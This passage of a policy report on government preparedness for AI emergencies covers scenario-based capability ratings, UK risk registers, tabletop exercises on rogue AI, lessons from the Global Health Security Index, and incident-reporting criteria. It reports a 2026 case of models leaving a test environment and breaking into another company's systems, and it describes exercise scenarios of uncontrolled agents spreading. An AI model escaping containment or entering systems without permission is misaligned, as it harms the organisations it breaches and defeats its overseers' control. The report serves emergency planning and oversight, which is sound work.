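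These are good reasons to collect the data, but they do not justify publishing exact ranks. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues list the highest- and lowest-scoring countries alphabetically within each group, so that readers do not treat small differences as meaningful. A compiler could also print a range beside each rank that includes the results from geometric means. Only 12 points separate 13th place from 40th in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, so the ranges would probably overlap for most of those 28 countries.

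## Scenario studies of what governments could do in an AI emergency

Scenario studies start from an imagined emergency. Planners in defence, flood control and bank supervision often do the same when they cannot tell how likely each danger is. The likelihood of AI dangers is also hard to judge. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, point out that there is little history to learn from, that models change quickly, and that tests do not always predict how a model will behave in use. They recommend reducing society's weak points, limiting how far harm can spread and staying able to adapt. A government with a limited budget would still have to decide what to fix first, and Mengesha and colleagues proposed a method in August 2026 to help with that choice.

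### From scenarios to a list of needs

Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological harm and AI-assisted cyberattack. For each class, they picked three choices with two options each and looked for scenarios to fit each of the eight combinations.

| Threat class | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
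| Loss of control | Few or many hold the AI capability | Tangible or intangible harm | The AI has or has not repeatedly improved itself |
| Concentration of power | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | Authorised or unauthorised use | The AI acts alone or a human approves |
| Biological harm | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | Authorised or unauthorised use | Few or many hold the AI capability |
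| Cyberattack | Someone intends the outcome or nobody does | Few or many hold the AI capability | The AI acts alone or a human approves |

The hypothetical attack on the electricity firms is a loss-of-control scenario. One company holds the model, the harm is tangible, and the model has not improved itself. Changing one of these features creates a different emergency, such as the same attack by a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

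Working through the combinations stops planners from choosing only the disasters they find easiest to imagine. In the mid-2000s, the US government based a list of emergency capabilities on 15 scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list leaned heavily towards that threat. The new set is also biased, because Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe scenario whenever several fitted a combination. It therefore provides little information about frequent, moderate accidents, which Jackson argues could offset much of the benefit a country gets from AI.

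Each capability in the study is an action on a target. "Contain" and "computing power", for example, combine to mean cutting a model off from the chips it runs on. The researchers listed 65 such pairs. For each pair in each scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions:

1. **Applicable:** does the scenario create a need for this capability?
2. **Deployable:** could a competent government use it in time without having prepared for it?
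3. **Necessary:** would the response fail without it because nothing could replace it?

The rater then gives two scores, each on a three-point scale. The effectiveness score ranges from no noticeable difference to a change in the course of the crisis. The side-effects score ranges from cost and effort alone to harm that lasts for years or falls on people the crisis hardly threatened.

In the invented incident, a rater might judge that cutting off computing power was applicable as soon as the model reached the rented servers. It would not be deployable if officials needed weeks to find the cloud company and obtain a legal order. It would be necessary if no other measure could stop the model. The rater might call it only partly effective if copies of the model could be running elsewhere. It might get a middling score for side effects if other customers also lost their servers.

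Timing also affects the ratings. Raters judge a capability at the earliest moment when it is needed, a well-meaning government would know it is needed and agree to act, and the action could reach its target. For example, a government gets no credit for the fact that disconnecting the servers an hour after the escape might have worked if it had not yet heard of the escape by then.

Mengesha and colleagues calculate the share of scenarios in which a capability satisfies a rule, rather than adding the ratings into a total. A government can choose the rule that suits its aims.

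| Rule | When a capability passes |
|---|---|
| No regret | It is applicable and at least partly effective, without severe side effects |
| Decisive only | It changes the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | It is at least partly effective and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It is at least partly effective and has no substitute |
| Worst case | It is load-bearing in a scenario that threatens human survival |

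### Results of the pilot

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The researchers did the rating themselves, rated each capability at most twice, and do not put much weight on the resulting order. A full study would need thousands of expert judgements. The researchers also tried using language models as raters, but say the models' ratings need to be checked against experts' judgement first.

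Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If a larger study confirms this, governments could begin with coordination before they agree on which AI disaster is most likely. Mengesha and colleagues suggest two steps that need few resources: naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and checking which contacts at AI companies, suppliers and foreign regulators would help.

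The order changed under the decisive-only rule. Containing a model already in use passed in 32% of scenarios, the highest share. Mobilising institutions passed in just 4%, since coordination may help in nearly every emergency but seldom ends one by itself.

The pilot also found large differences between threats. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, whereas biological scenarios had few indispensable ones. The researchers compared what each class of scenario required with what a competent government could improvise. The shortfall was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, but 38% for biological harm and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions could do part of the work in biological and cyber emergencies, such as hospitals treating patients in an epidemic that an AI model helped to start.

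A country's average score is misleading if a single gap can make the whole response fail. Suppose a government needs 12 capabilities at once, and each has a 90% chance of working, independently of the others. The average is 90%, but the chance that all 12 work is 0.9¹², or about 28%. An average would be less misleading in a biological emergency, where officials could more often replace a failed measure with another.

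The figure of 12 may overstate how fragile a response would be. It is the highest count for any scenario, and it depends on the raters' belief that nothing could replace a missing capability. In a real crisis, people often find substitutes that planners did not think of. But the researchers have not yet rated the other 52 capabilities, some of which may also be indispensable.

### Britain's risk register and capabilities assessment

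The British government ranks risks by likelihood and impact in its classified National Security Risk Assessment. The 2026 edition of the public version, the National Risk Register, has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. For each one, officials describe a reasonable worst case, meaning the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

An earlier guide to the classified assessment, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), explains how officials decided which risks to include. They looked for events that could credibly happen within two years. This generally meant evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year, or credible evidence that attackers had the intent and ability to strike and that Britain was vulnerable. Officials could also leave out a risk if they had too little evidence to assess it, or if a more likely one would have similar consequences.

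Mengesha and colleagues object that such rules exclude the new and uncertain dangers that advanced AI creates. The minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000 may be the smaller problem, since some forecasts put severe AI risks well above it. It is harder to find acceptable evidence for an event that has never happened.

The government has since lengthened the time limit for some risks. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sets the limit at two years for malicious risks and five for all others. A criminal's theft of a model would presumably fall under the two-year limit and an accidental escape under the five-year one. The government is reviewing the whole method and plans changes from 2027.

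Britain still classes AI as a chronic risk, a slow pressure like climate change, rather than an acute one that could require a sudden emergency response. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next risk register would include loss of control over AI. The Cabinet Office minister did not promise this in the written reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), but said that the technology department's own AI risk register covers such scenarios.

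The national register does include related emergencies, such as a national power cut and a cyberattack on data infrastructure. Britain plans for consequences that many risks share, so engineers could use the same plan to restore electricity after a storm or an AI attack. But a plan for power cuts would not help anyone trace or disconnect the escaped model. If the model stayed on the servers, it could attack the restored network again.

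A second exercise, the National Capabilities Assessment, comes closer to measuring preparedness. Officials examine 23 response capabilities against reasonable worst-case scenarios. In 2026 they set up, for the first time, a team to challenge the findings, according to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The government keeps the assessment internal but says it is acting on weaknesses it found across the system.

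Mengesha and colleagues consider this assessment Britain's only current way to prepare for a sudden AI emergency, but say it lacks a set of AI scenarios. Without these scenarios, officials could do well on all 23 capabilities and still not know whether anyone could shut down an escaped model. The researchers also found no department clearly responsible for working out which AI capabilities the government needs.

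Britain has rehearsed more thoroughly for pandemics than for AI emergencies. Its largest national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, brought together government departments, the devolved governments and local emergency planners over three main days. Much of that practice would be useful if someone used an AI model to help cause an epidemic.

### Planning for loss of control

In a July 2025 RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found that governments and companies had no common framework for such incidents. They had not agreed on the warning signs or on when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Developers did most of the testing and monitoring, with little outside checking. Gruetzemacher noticed a similar gap in research, where very few people study what to do after a loss of control, although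 many study how to prevent one.

Somani and colleagues recommended that governments agree on a definition and criteria for detection, consider compulsory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns. They also wanted developers to write procedures for escalating incidents and practise them regularly.

California and the EU have since made some reporting compulsory. But exercises in three European countries suggest that many officials still have not agreed on what would count as an emergency.

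### The European exercises

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a crisis exercise that RAND Europe, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

In the scenario, the government had publicly backed and funded the developer of FlowGPT, a frontier model that criminals then used for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competing open-weight model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards, so officials could no longer solve the problem through any influence they had over FlowGPT's developer.

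The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis and spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. National agencies did not know how exposed hospitals, power networks and other vital systems were, so the officials could not decide which to protect first. Talks with other governments were too slow.

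The government's support for FlowGPT also made it harder to act against the company, because doing so meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging an asset the state had paid for. This is a realistic concern for governments that want a national AI champion. An index that rewarded both public investment in AI and strict rules would probably fail to capture the conflict between them.

### American exercises on a rogue AI

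RAND ran four two-hour exercises in the United States, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack disrupted vehicles, robots, water and power, and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading around the world and had begun taking over factories.

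*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that the players' greatest difficulty at first was finding out who was responsible for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for a military confrontation, but if a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They could hardly do both at once. Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered and strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure.

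The players also wanted to shut down only the most dangerous systems, but they did not know which systems those were or whether the government could shut them down. They expected to depend on private companies for AI expertise and access to the affected networks. Many thought current capabilities would be inadequate, and they believed the country had not done the thinking needed to write a detailed response plan.

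Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former officials and the rest analysts. One session had only officials, while another had just one official. Because of this mix, and because nobody tried to disconnect a real server or call a real cloud company, the results are better evidence of what informed people think the government lacks than of how its agencies would perform.

The choice of scenario also affects what players ask for. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) list better disease surveillance and early warning among the proposals in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, which is about a biological threat. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found that players' advice about a race to build human-level AI depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who thought the first country to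 build it would gain a large advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures.

### Military and cyber exercises

Other exercises have focused on hostile states that use AI. At JATEC, a joint NATO and Ukrainian centre in Poland, allied teams practised responding to an attack that combined AI with other methods. Some participants joined remotely from their own countries, and they struggled to coordinate across time zones, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. It also reported that ministries often "work beside each other but not with each other". Governments dealing with an escaped model would have the same trouble coordinating, probably with less time to fix it.

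In July 2026, members of two committees of the US House of Representatives took part in an exercise simulating a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how an AI agent played the Chinese government, drawing on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. The American team protected ports and other transport hubs but left commercial logistics software exposed, and the agent shifted its attacks to that software.

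An opponent that adapts can find gaps that a fixed scenario's designers did not include. But the token rules greatly simplified a cyberattack, and the players were legislators, who would not run the response in a real crisis.

The US Army held a similar exercise with Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies. In its 2027 scenario, AI-driven attacks kept adapting to the Army's defences, arguably faster than human defenders could respond. Breaking Defense reported that an Army adviser asked afterwards whether the amount of human control over the defence should depend on the situation. Governments would be wise to settle that question before an attack, because defenders who wait for permission may be too slow, while an automated defence could shut down the wrong systems.

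Much larger exercises already test ordinary cyber defence. In June 2026 more than 5,000 people took part in Cyber Europe, which simulated attacks on rail and shipping networks, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026). The exercise was the first test of the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve and its updated plan for cyber crises. Both would be useful to electricity firms under attack, whatever the source. But simulated attacks on transport networks do not test whether officials could persuade a developer to help them identify a rogue model.

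AI companies are making their own plans for worst cases, as Curi (2026) reported in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Governments would benefit from joining this planning, since officials in both the American and European exercises expected to need information from the companies.

### Comparing countries with the same scenarios

No one has yet applied one scenario method to many countries. The exercise in Germany, the Netherlands and France comes closest, but Shamir and colleagues report the three sessions' findings together and give no country scores. Even separate scores would have shown only how three small groups of officials performed over a few hours. The other exercises used different stories, roles and rules. There is little public evidence of similar exercises in China.

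Mengesha and colleagues have so far mapped only what a government would need. When judging whether a capability was deployable, they assumed a generally competent government rather than a particular one. They call comparisons between countries the natural next step, and expect the same list of needs to work everywhere but the means of meeting them to vary. For instance, a government can cut off computing power more easily if the data centre is in its own territory.

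Researchers could give each government the same scenarios and ask for specific evidence, such as the law that allows a shutdown, the official on duty at night, and the date of the last drill. Many governments would refuse to reveal their weak points. The scenarios should be easier to share, because Mengesha and colleagues drew theirs entirely from published sources. Allied governments could test themselves in private and publish only which tasks they had rehearsed and when.

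## What happened when preparedness was tested

No AI catastrophe has yet shown whether highly ranked countries cope better than others. The closest precedent is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which ranked countries by their readiness for epidemics and came out in October 2019, a few months before COVID-19 spread around the world. Researchers could therefore check its predictive validity, meaning whether countries with higher scores fared better in the pandemic.

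### A ranking published just before a pandemic

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced the index with the Economist Intelligence Unit. They scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: prevention, detection, response, health care, compliance with international norms, and a "risk environment" that includes political stability and public confidence in government. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. Both were well inside the top tier, labelled "most prepared".

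The Global Health Security Index did poorly in the first comparisons with COVID-19 outcomes. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) ranked 36 OECD countries on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries up to 15 May 2020, and averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, meaning that countries ranked higher on the index tended to do worse.

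That was a rough test. Tests and recoveries made up half of the result, but some countries counted people tested while others counted samples, and New Zealand's recovery rate came out at an impossible 124%.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 with countries' scores on the index and on the Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary assessment that the World Health Organization (WHO) runs. The two sets of scores agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but this did not show that either could predict death rates. Their correlations with death rates were only 0.31 and 0.37, and better scores again went with more deaths.

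The result also depended on the cutoff date. For the larger EU countries and Britain, Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found a correlation between scores and death rates of 0.52 early in the pandemic, none by the end of 2020, and −0.55 by July 2021. This change may be because the virus reached some well-connected countries first.

### Why the way of counting deaths changes the answer

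Many early studies relied on government-reported deaths. A country with good laboratories and death records finds more of its COVID-19 deaths, and its laboratories also earn it points on the index. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimated that high-income countries reported about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. Richer countries also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 killed mostly older people.

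An invented example shows the effect of correcting for both problems. Two countries have 10 million people each. In a reference country, the disease kills 1% of people over 65 and 0.05% of everyone else.

| | Country A (high score) | Country B (low score) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths reported | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of deaths detected | 90% | 10% |
| Actual deaths | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People over 65 | 2 million | 0.5 million |
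| Deaths expected at the reference rates | 24,000 | 9,750 |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 0.42 | 1.03 |

Country A's reported deaths are nine times as high as Country B's. Correcting for undercounting makes the two equal. Adjusting for age as well makes Country B's result about two and a half times as bad as Country A's, because fewer deaths would be expected in such a young population.

The real figures moved in the same direction. After adjusting for national income, a 10% higher score on the index was associated with 9% more reported deaths 300 days into a country's outbreak. Correcting for undercounting changed this to 1% fewer deaths, and also adjusting for age changed it to 10% fewer, with a plausible range from no difference to about 19% fewer.

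*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, covered 183 countries up to the end of 2021. It used excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected in normal times and include undiagnosed COVID-19 deaths. The correlation between index scores and excess death rates was 0.11 before adjusting for age and −0.39 afterwards, so higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure. The correlation remained after adjusting for national income, but the United States still ranked only 41st out of 57 high-income countries.

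### Does the corrected result hold?

Whether the 2023 result holds depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are right. It used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), an American research centre. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates from the WHO and The Economist, the link disappeared. IHME's estimates are generally two to three times the WHO's for countries that scored below 40 on the index. Many of these countries lack reliable death records, so all three organisations rely on statistical models there. The finding therefore depends most on the countries with the least evidence about deaths.

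Studies that correct for age and undercounting do not always find that countries with higher GHS Index scores had better COVID-19 outcomes. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) made both corrections for 177 countries, also using IHME's figures. It examined infections separately from the share of infected people who died, and adjusted for more background conditions, including altitude, season and body weight. None of its 12 preparedness measures, which included the GHS Index and its categories, was meaningfully associated with either outcome.

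Countries where people trusted their government and one another had fewer infections, as did countries with less corruption. If the relationship is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections by about 40%, and raising trust in government would have cut them by 13%. But causation is far from certain, because countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption.

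In the 2023 study, individual parts of the index varied widely in how strongly they correlated with age-adjusted excess deaths. The correlation was −0.60 for government effectiveness, −0.27 for emergency planning, −0.12 for exercising those plans, and −0.03 for emergency response operations. The last two were too weak to distinguish from chance. Exercises may still be useful, since the index records only whether public evidence of them exists. But the result does little to support giving countries points for documents.

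After COVID-19 began, the makers of the GHS Index added 31 questions, some of them about government effectiveness, according to the index's website. The 2023 study mainly used this revised edition, whose makers had already seen part of the pandemic when they chose the questions. Ledesma and colleagues got nearly identical results with 2019 scores, but the makers have also recalculated those scores with the new questions, so this test may not have used the scores published in 2019.

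*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), the newest study, relies less on modelled deaths. It covers only the 59 countries with complete monthly death records and index scores. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. When the researchers separated advanced economies from emerging ones, the link weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Advanced economies had higher scores and fewer excess deaths, which is enough to produce a correlation across all 59 countries even if the scores don't predict which advanced economies had fewer deaths.

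Together, the studies suggest that the index could partly distinguish countries with strong institutions from those without. They give little reason to trust its ranking of the top countries, which is the part newspapers and governments quote most.

### What the index makers reply

In April 2020, GHS Index's *The U.S. and COVID-19* responded that first place had never meant the United States was adequately prepared, since the main finding was that no country was. The index had recorded some of the country's weaknesses. The United States ranked 175th of 195 countries on access to health care and scored zero on public confidence in government, though its overall score of 83.5 obscured that zero.

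The GHS Index team later explained that some American assets only "existed on paper", such as the national stockpile of protective equipment, which officials had not properly refilled after the 2009 flu pandemic. American laboratories could develop their own COVID-19 tests, but federal restrictions stopped them until 29 February 2020. The team also blamed overconfident leaders and underfunded local health departments.

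NTI acknowledged that the index "did not anticipate an inadequate response" by high-scoring countries. The 2023 study, which had three NTI employees among its authors, describes the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to predict how countries would respond. That is a reasonable defence of the data, but it is less convincing for a published ranking with a tier called "most prepared", which most readers would take as a prediction.

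### What carries over to AI

The most direct lesson concerns undercounting. A government that looks hard for AI incidents will find more of them, just as a country with good laboratories found more COVID-19 deaths. Comparing recorded AI incidents with preparedness scores could therefore make better-prepared countries appear to do worse, as happened in the early pandemic studies. The *Global Index for AI Safety* already has this flaw.

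Researchers would also need to adjust for each country's exposure to AI, as the equivalent of the age adjustment. A country whose hospitals and power companies all run on AI agents could suffer more from the same attack than one that barely uses them, even if its government responded better. Researchers have no agreed way to calculate how much harm to expect in a country given its exposure.

The unused stockpile and the delayed tests have AI counterparts, such as a shutdown power that nobody knows how to use or a safety institute that is not allowed to examine a model. The finding on trust applies less directly to AI, because slowing a virus required millions of people to change their behaviour, whereas disconnecting an escaped model might require a few dozen engineers and officials. In that case, trust between governments and AI companies might matter more than public trust. But if someone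 used AI to start an epidemic, public trust would matter as much as it did in 2020.

The biggest difference is the number of outcomes researchers can compare. COVID-19 reached nearly every country, so one event gave them more than 170. An AI incident might seriously affect only a few countries. With ten countries, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The −0.39 correlation in the 2023 study was significant with 183 countries but would not be with ten.

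Each government could also decide for itself when to close schools, but most have no authority over a frontier AI developer. A country could therefore escape or suffer harm depending on whether an American company fixed a fault in time, regardless of how well the country had prepared.

AI also changes faster than most public health systems, so a ranking from the previous year might describe laws and models that no longer matter. According to the GHS Index website, research by the index's makers found that countries built some capacity during the pandemic. They had time to do this because the pandemic lasted for years, but an attack by an AI model could be over in days.

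### April 2026: who could see Mythos

There has been no AI catastrophe, but a few events in 2026 were small tests of how governments behave. The first began in April, when Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. It gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

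Governments' access to the model depended on their relationships with Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month, and American officials probably had early access under their 2024 agreement with the company. The EU's cybersecurity agency had to wait for Anthropic to offer it access. It is unclear how many other governments could examine the model, or when.

The American government reacted quickly in one respect. On 7 April, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with bank heads, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Gathering AI Storm and Challenge to Stability* (2026), an essay by a retired US Army officer. Eight weeks later, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier models that directed the Treasury to lead a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and decide which to repair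 first.

Those sensible steps show that senior officials could recognise a danger and call the right people, but not how many banks repaired their systems. Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards, about two months after the restricted launch, so countries outside the first group had little time to catch up.

Small Wars Journal also claims that companies were soon using Chinese open-weight models with "Mythos-like capabilities". The British and American tests of Kimi K3 in July suggest otherwise, since that model did much worse than the leading American ones at exploiting browser flaws. Restricting Mythos probably did give some extra time to prepare, but only to those who had access or received a warning.

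### July 2026: who learned of the break-in

On 22 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases where its models had entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to Small Wars Journal, Meta, the company Frontier Security and Britain's AI Security Institute also reported possible rogue behaviour by AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all worked with the same testing contractor, so the incidents may have had a common cause.

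Anthropic's discovery is the most worrying part for detection because the company found its cases by looking back after a competitor's announcement. Its ordinary monitoring had therefore missed them or failed to identify what they were, even though Anthropic was best placed to notice them. A government that relied on developers' reports could not have learned of these cases any sooner.

It is unclear when OpenAI first told any government, and it may have had no legal duty to do so. California's law usually requires companies to report losing control of a model only if someone is killed or injured. The EU's rules did not become enforceable until 11 days after the disclosure, and they may not cover a model that is still being tested. Ordinary cybersecurity law might have required the victim, rather than OpenAI, to report the break-in.

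The table shows the main public steps that American and EU authorities took afterwards.

| Date in 2026 | Days after disclosure | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 24 August | 33 | The EU's AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information |
| 29 September | 69 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord with the White House |
| October | 71 to 101 | The AI Office sends formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose voluntary answers it considers insufficient |
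| 3 December | 134 | The six companies and US officials agree deadlines for auditors and technical controls |

The White House also held confidential talks with companies in August. The accord was only partly a response to the July incidents, since it covered much more. All these steps concern investigation and prevention. They provide almost no evidence about emergency response, because the public record does not show a government having to find a model that was still running or order anyone to disconnect it.

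### Would reporting rules have raised the alarm?

Reporting rules help only if they pick out the incidents that matter. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs international attention, then applied them to ten real cases.

An assessor first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident and whether the rules cover it. The assessor then immediately escalates three kinds of incident, even if nobody has yet been hurt: AI help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's trained parameters, and a developer losing control of a model. For other incidents, the assessor groups cases with the same cause and considers how severe the harm is, whether it crosses borders and whether it is reversible. Finally, the assessor considers near misses. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert"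 that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" that no international response is needed.

| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used an AI model for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of an image generator made sexualised fakes of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian influence campaigns used AI-generated news | Escalate |
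| A network of websites planted false claims in AI training data | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| An army reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| An AI company allegedly failed to report warning signs about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

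The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI, such as the espionage campaign, and were harder to apply to gradual harm. The image generator produced about 6,700 fakes an hour at its peak, and an assessor who looked at each one separately might never have raised the alarm. EU financial rules already require banks to count together computer failures that share a cause, but Gomez and colleagues found no working equivalent in California's law or the EU's AI Act. For continuous harm, they propose watching for an abnormal rise, as banks do with fraud.

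They also found that both laws usually require a report only after harm has occurred. A developer may know that it has lost control of a model without knowing what the model has done elsewhere, while a victim may see the damage but not its source. Their criteria would probably have put the July break-in at the highest level immediately, as a loss of control. This is somewhat uncertain because they also classed the case of the agent that attacked the software maintainer as a loss of control, but gave it only an alert.

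The researchers tested their own criteria on incidents they had chosen, and other assessors might have reached different results. The severity scale also needs work. An incident is supposed to reach level 4 before it escalates on severity, but the image and chatbot cases escalated without passing level 3 in any single category of harm. The study's criticism of the two laws is more reliable than its count of five escalations, because readers can check the criticism against the legal texts.

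### What the cases show about rank order

The United States and Britain came first and second in the *Global Index for AI Safety*, and their officials were among the first to deal with Mythos. A valid ranking would predict this, but so would a simple list of governments that had a frontier developer or a large testing institute. The Commerce Department's suspension of Mythos and Fable in June is similarly weak evidence that the ranking is valid, because only the American government had that kind of authority over Anthropic.

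The governments also faced different tasks. Britain tested a model, the United States warned banks and restricted a product, and the EU questioned companies. These responses are not enough to judge whether Britain is better prepared than the EU, and they provide even less basis for comparing South Korea with Japan or Italy with Brazil.

A fairer test would look at something every government could have done. Haider and colleagues, for example, measured how long each country took to detect its first COVID-19 case. Researchers could count the days between the announcement of Mythos and the first warning from each national cyber agency, then compare the results with scores published beforehand. They would have to allow for countries that received private briefings. The comparison would also test only how fast a government can issue a warning, and issuing a warning is much easier than shutting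 down a model.
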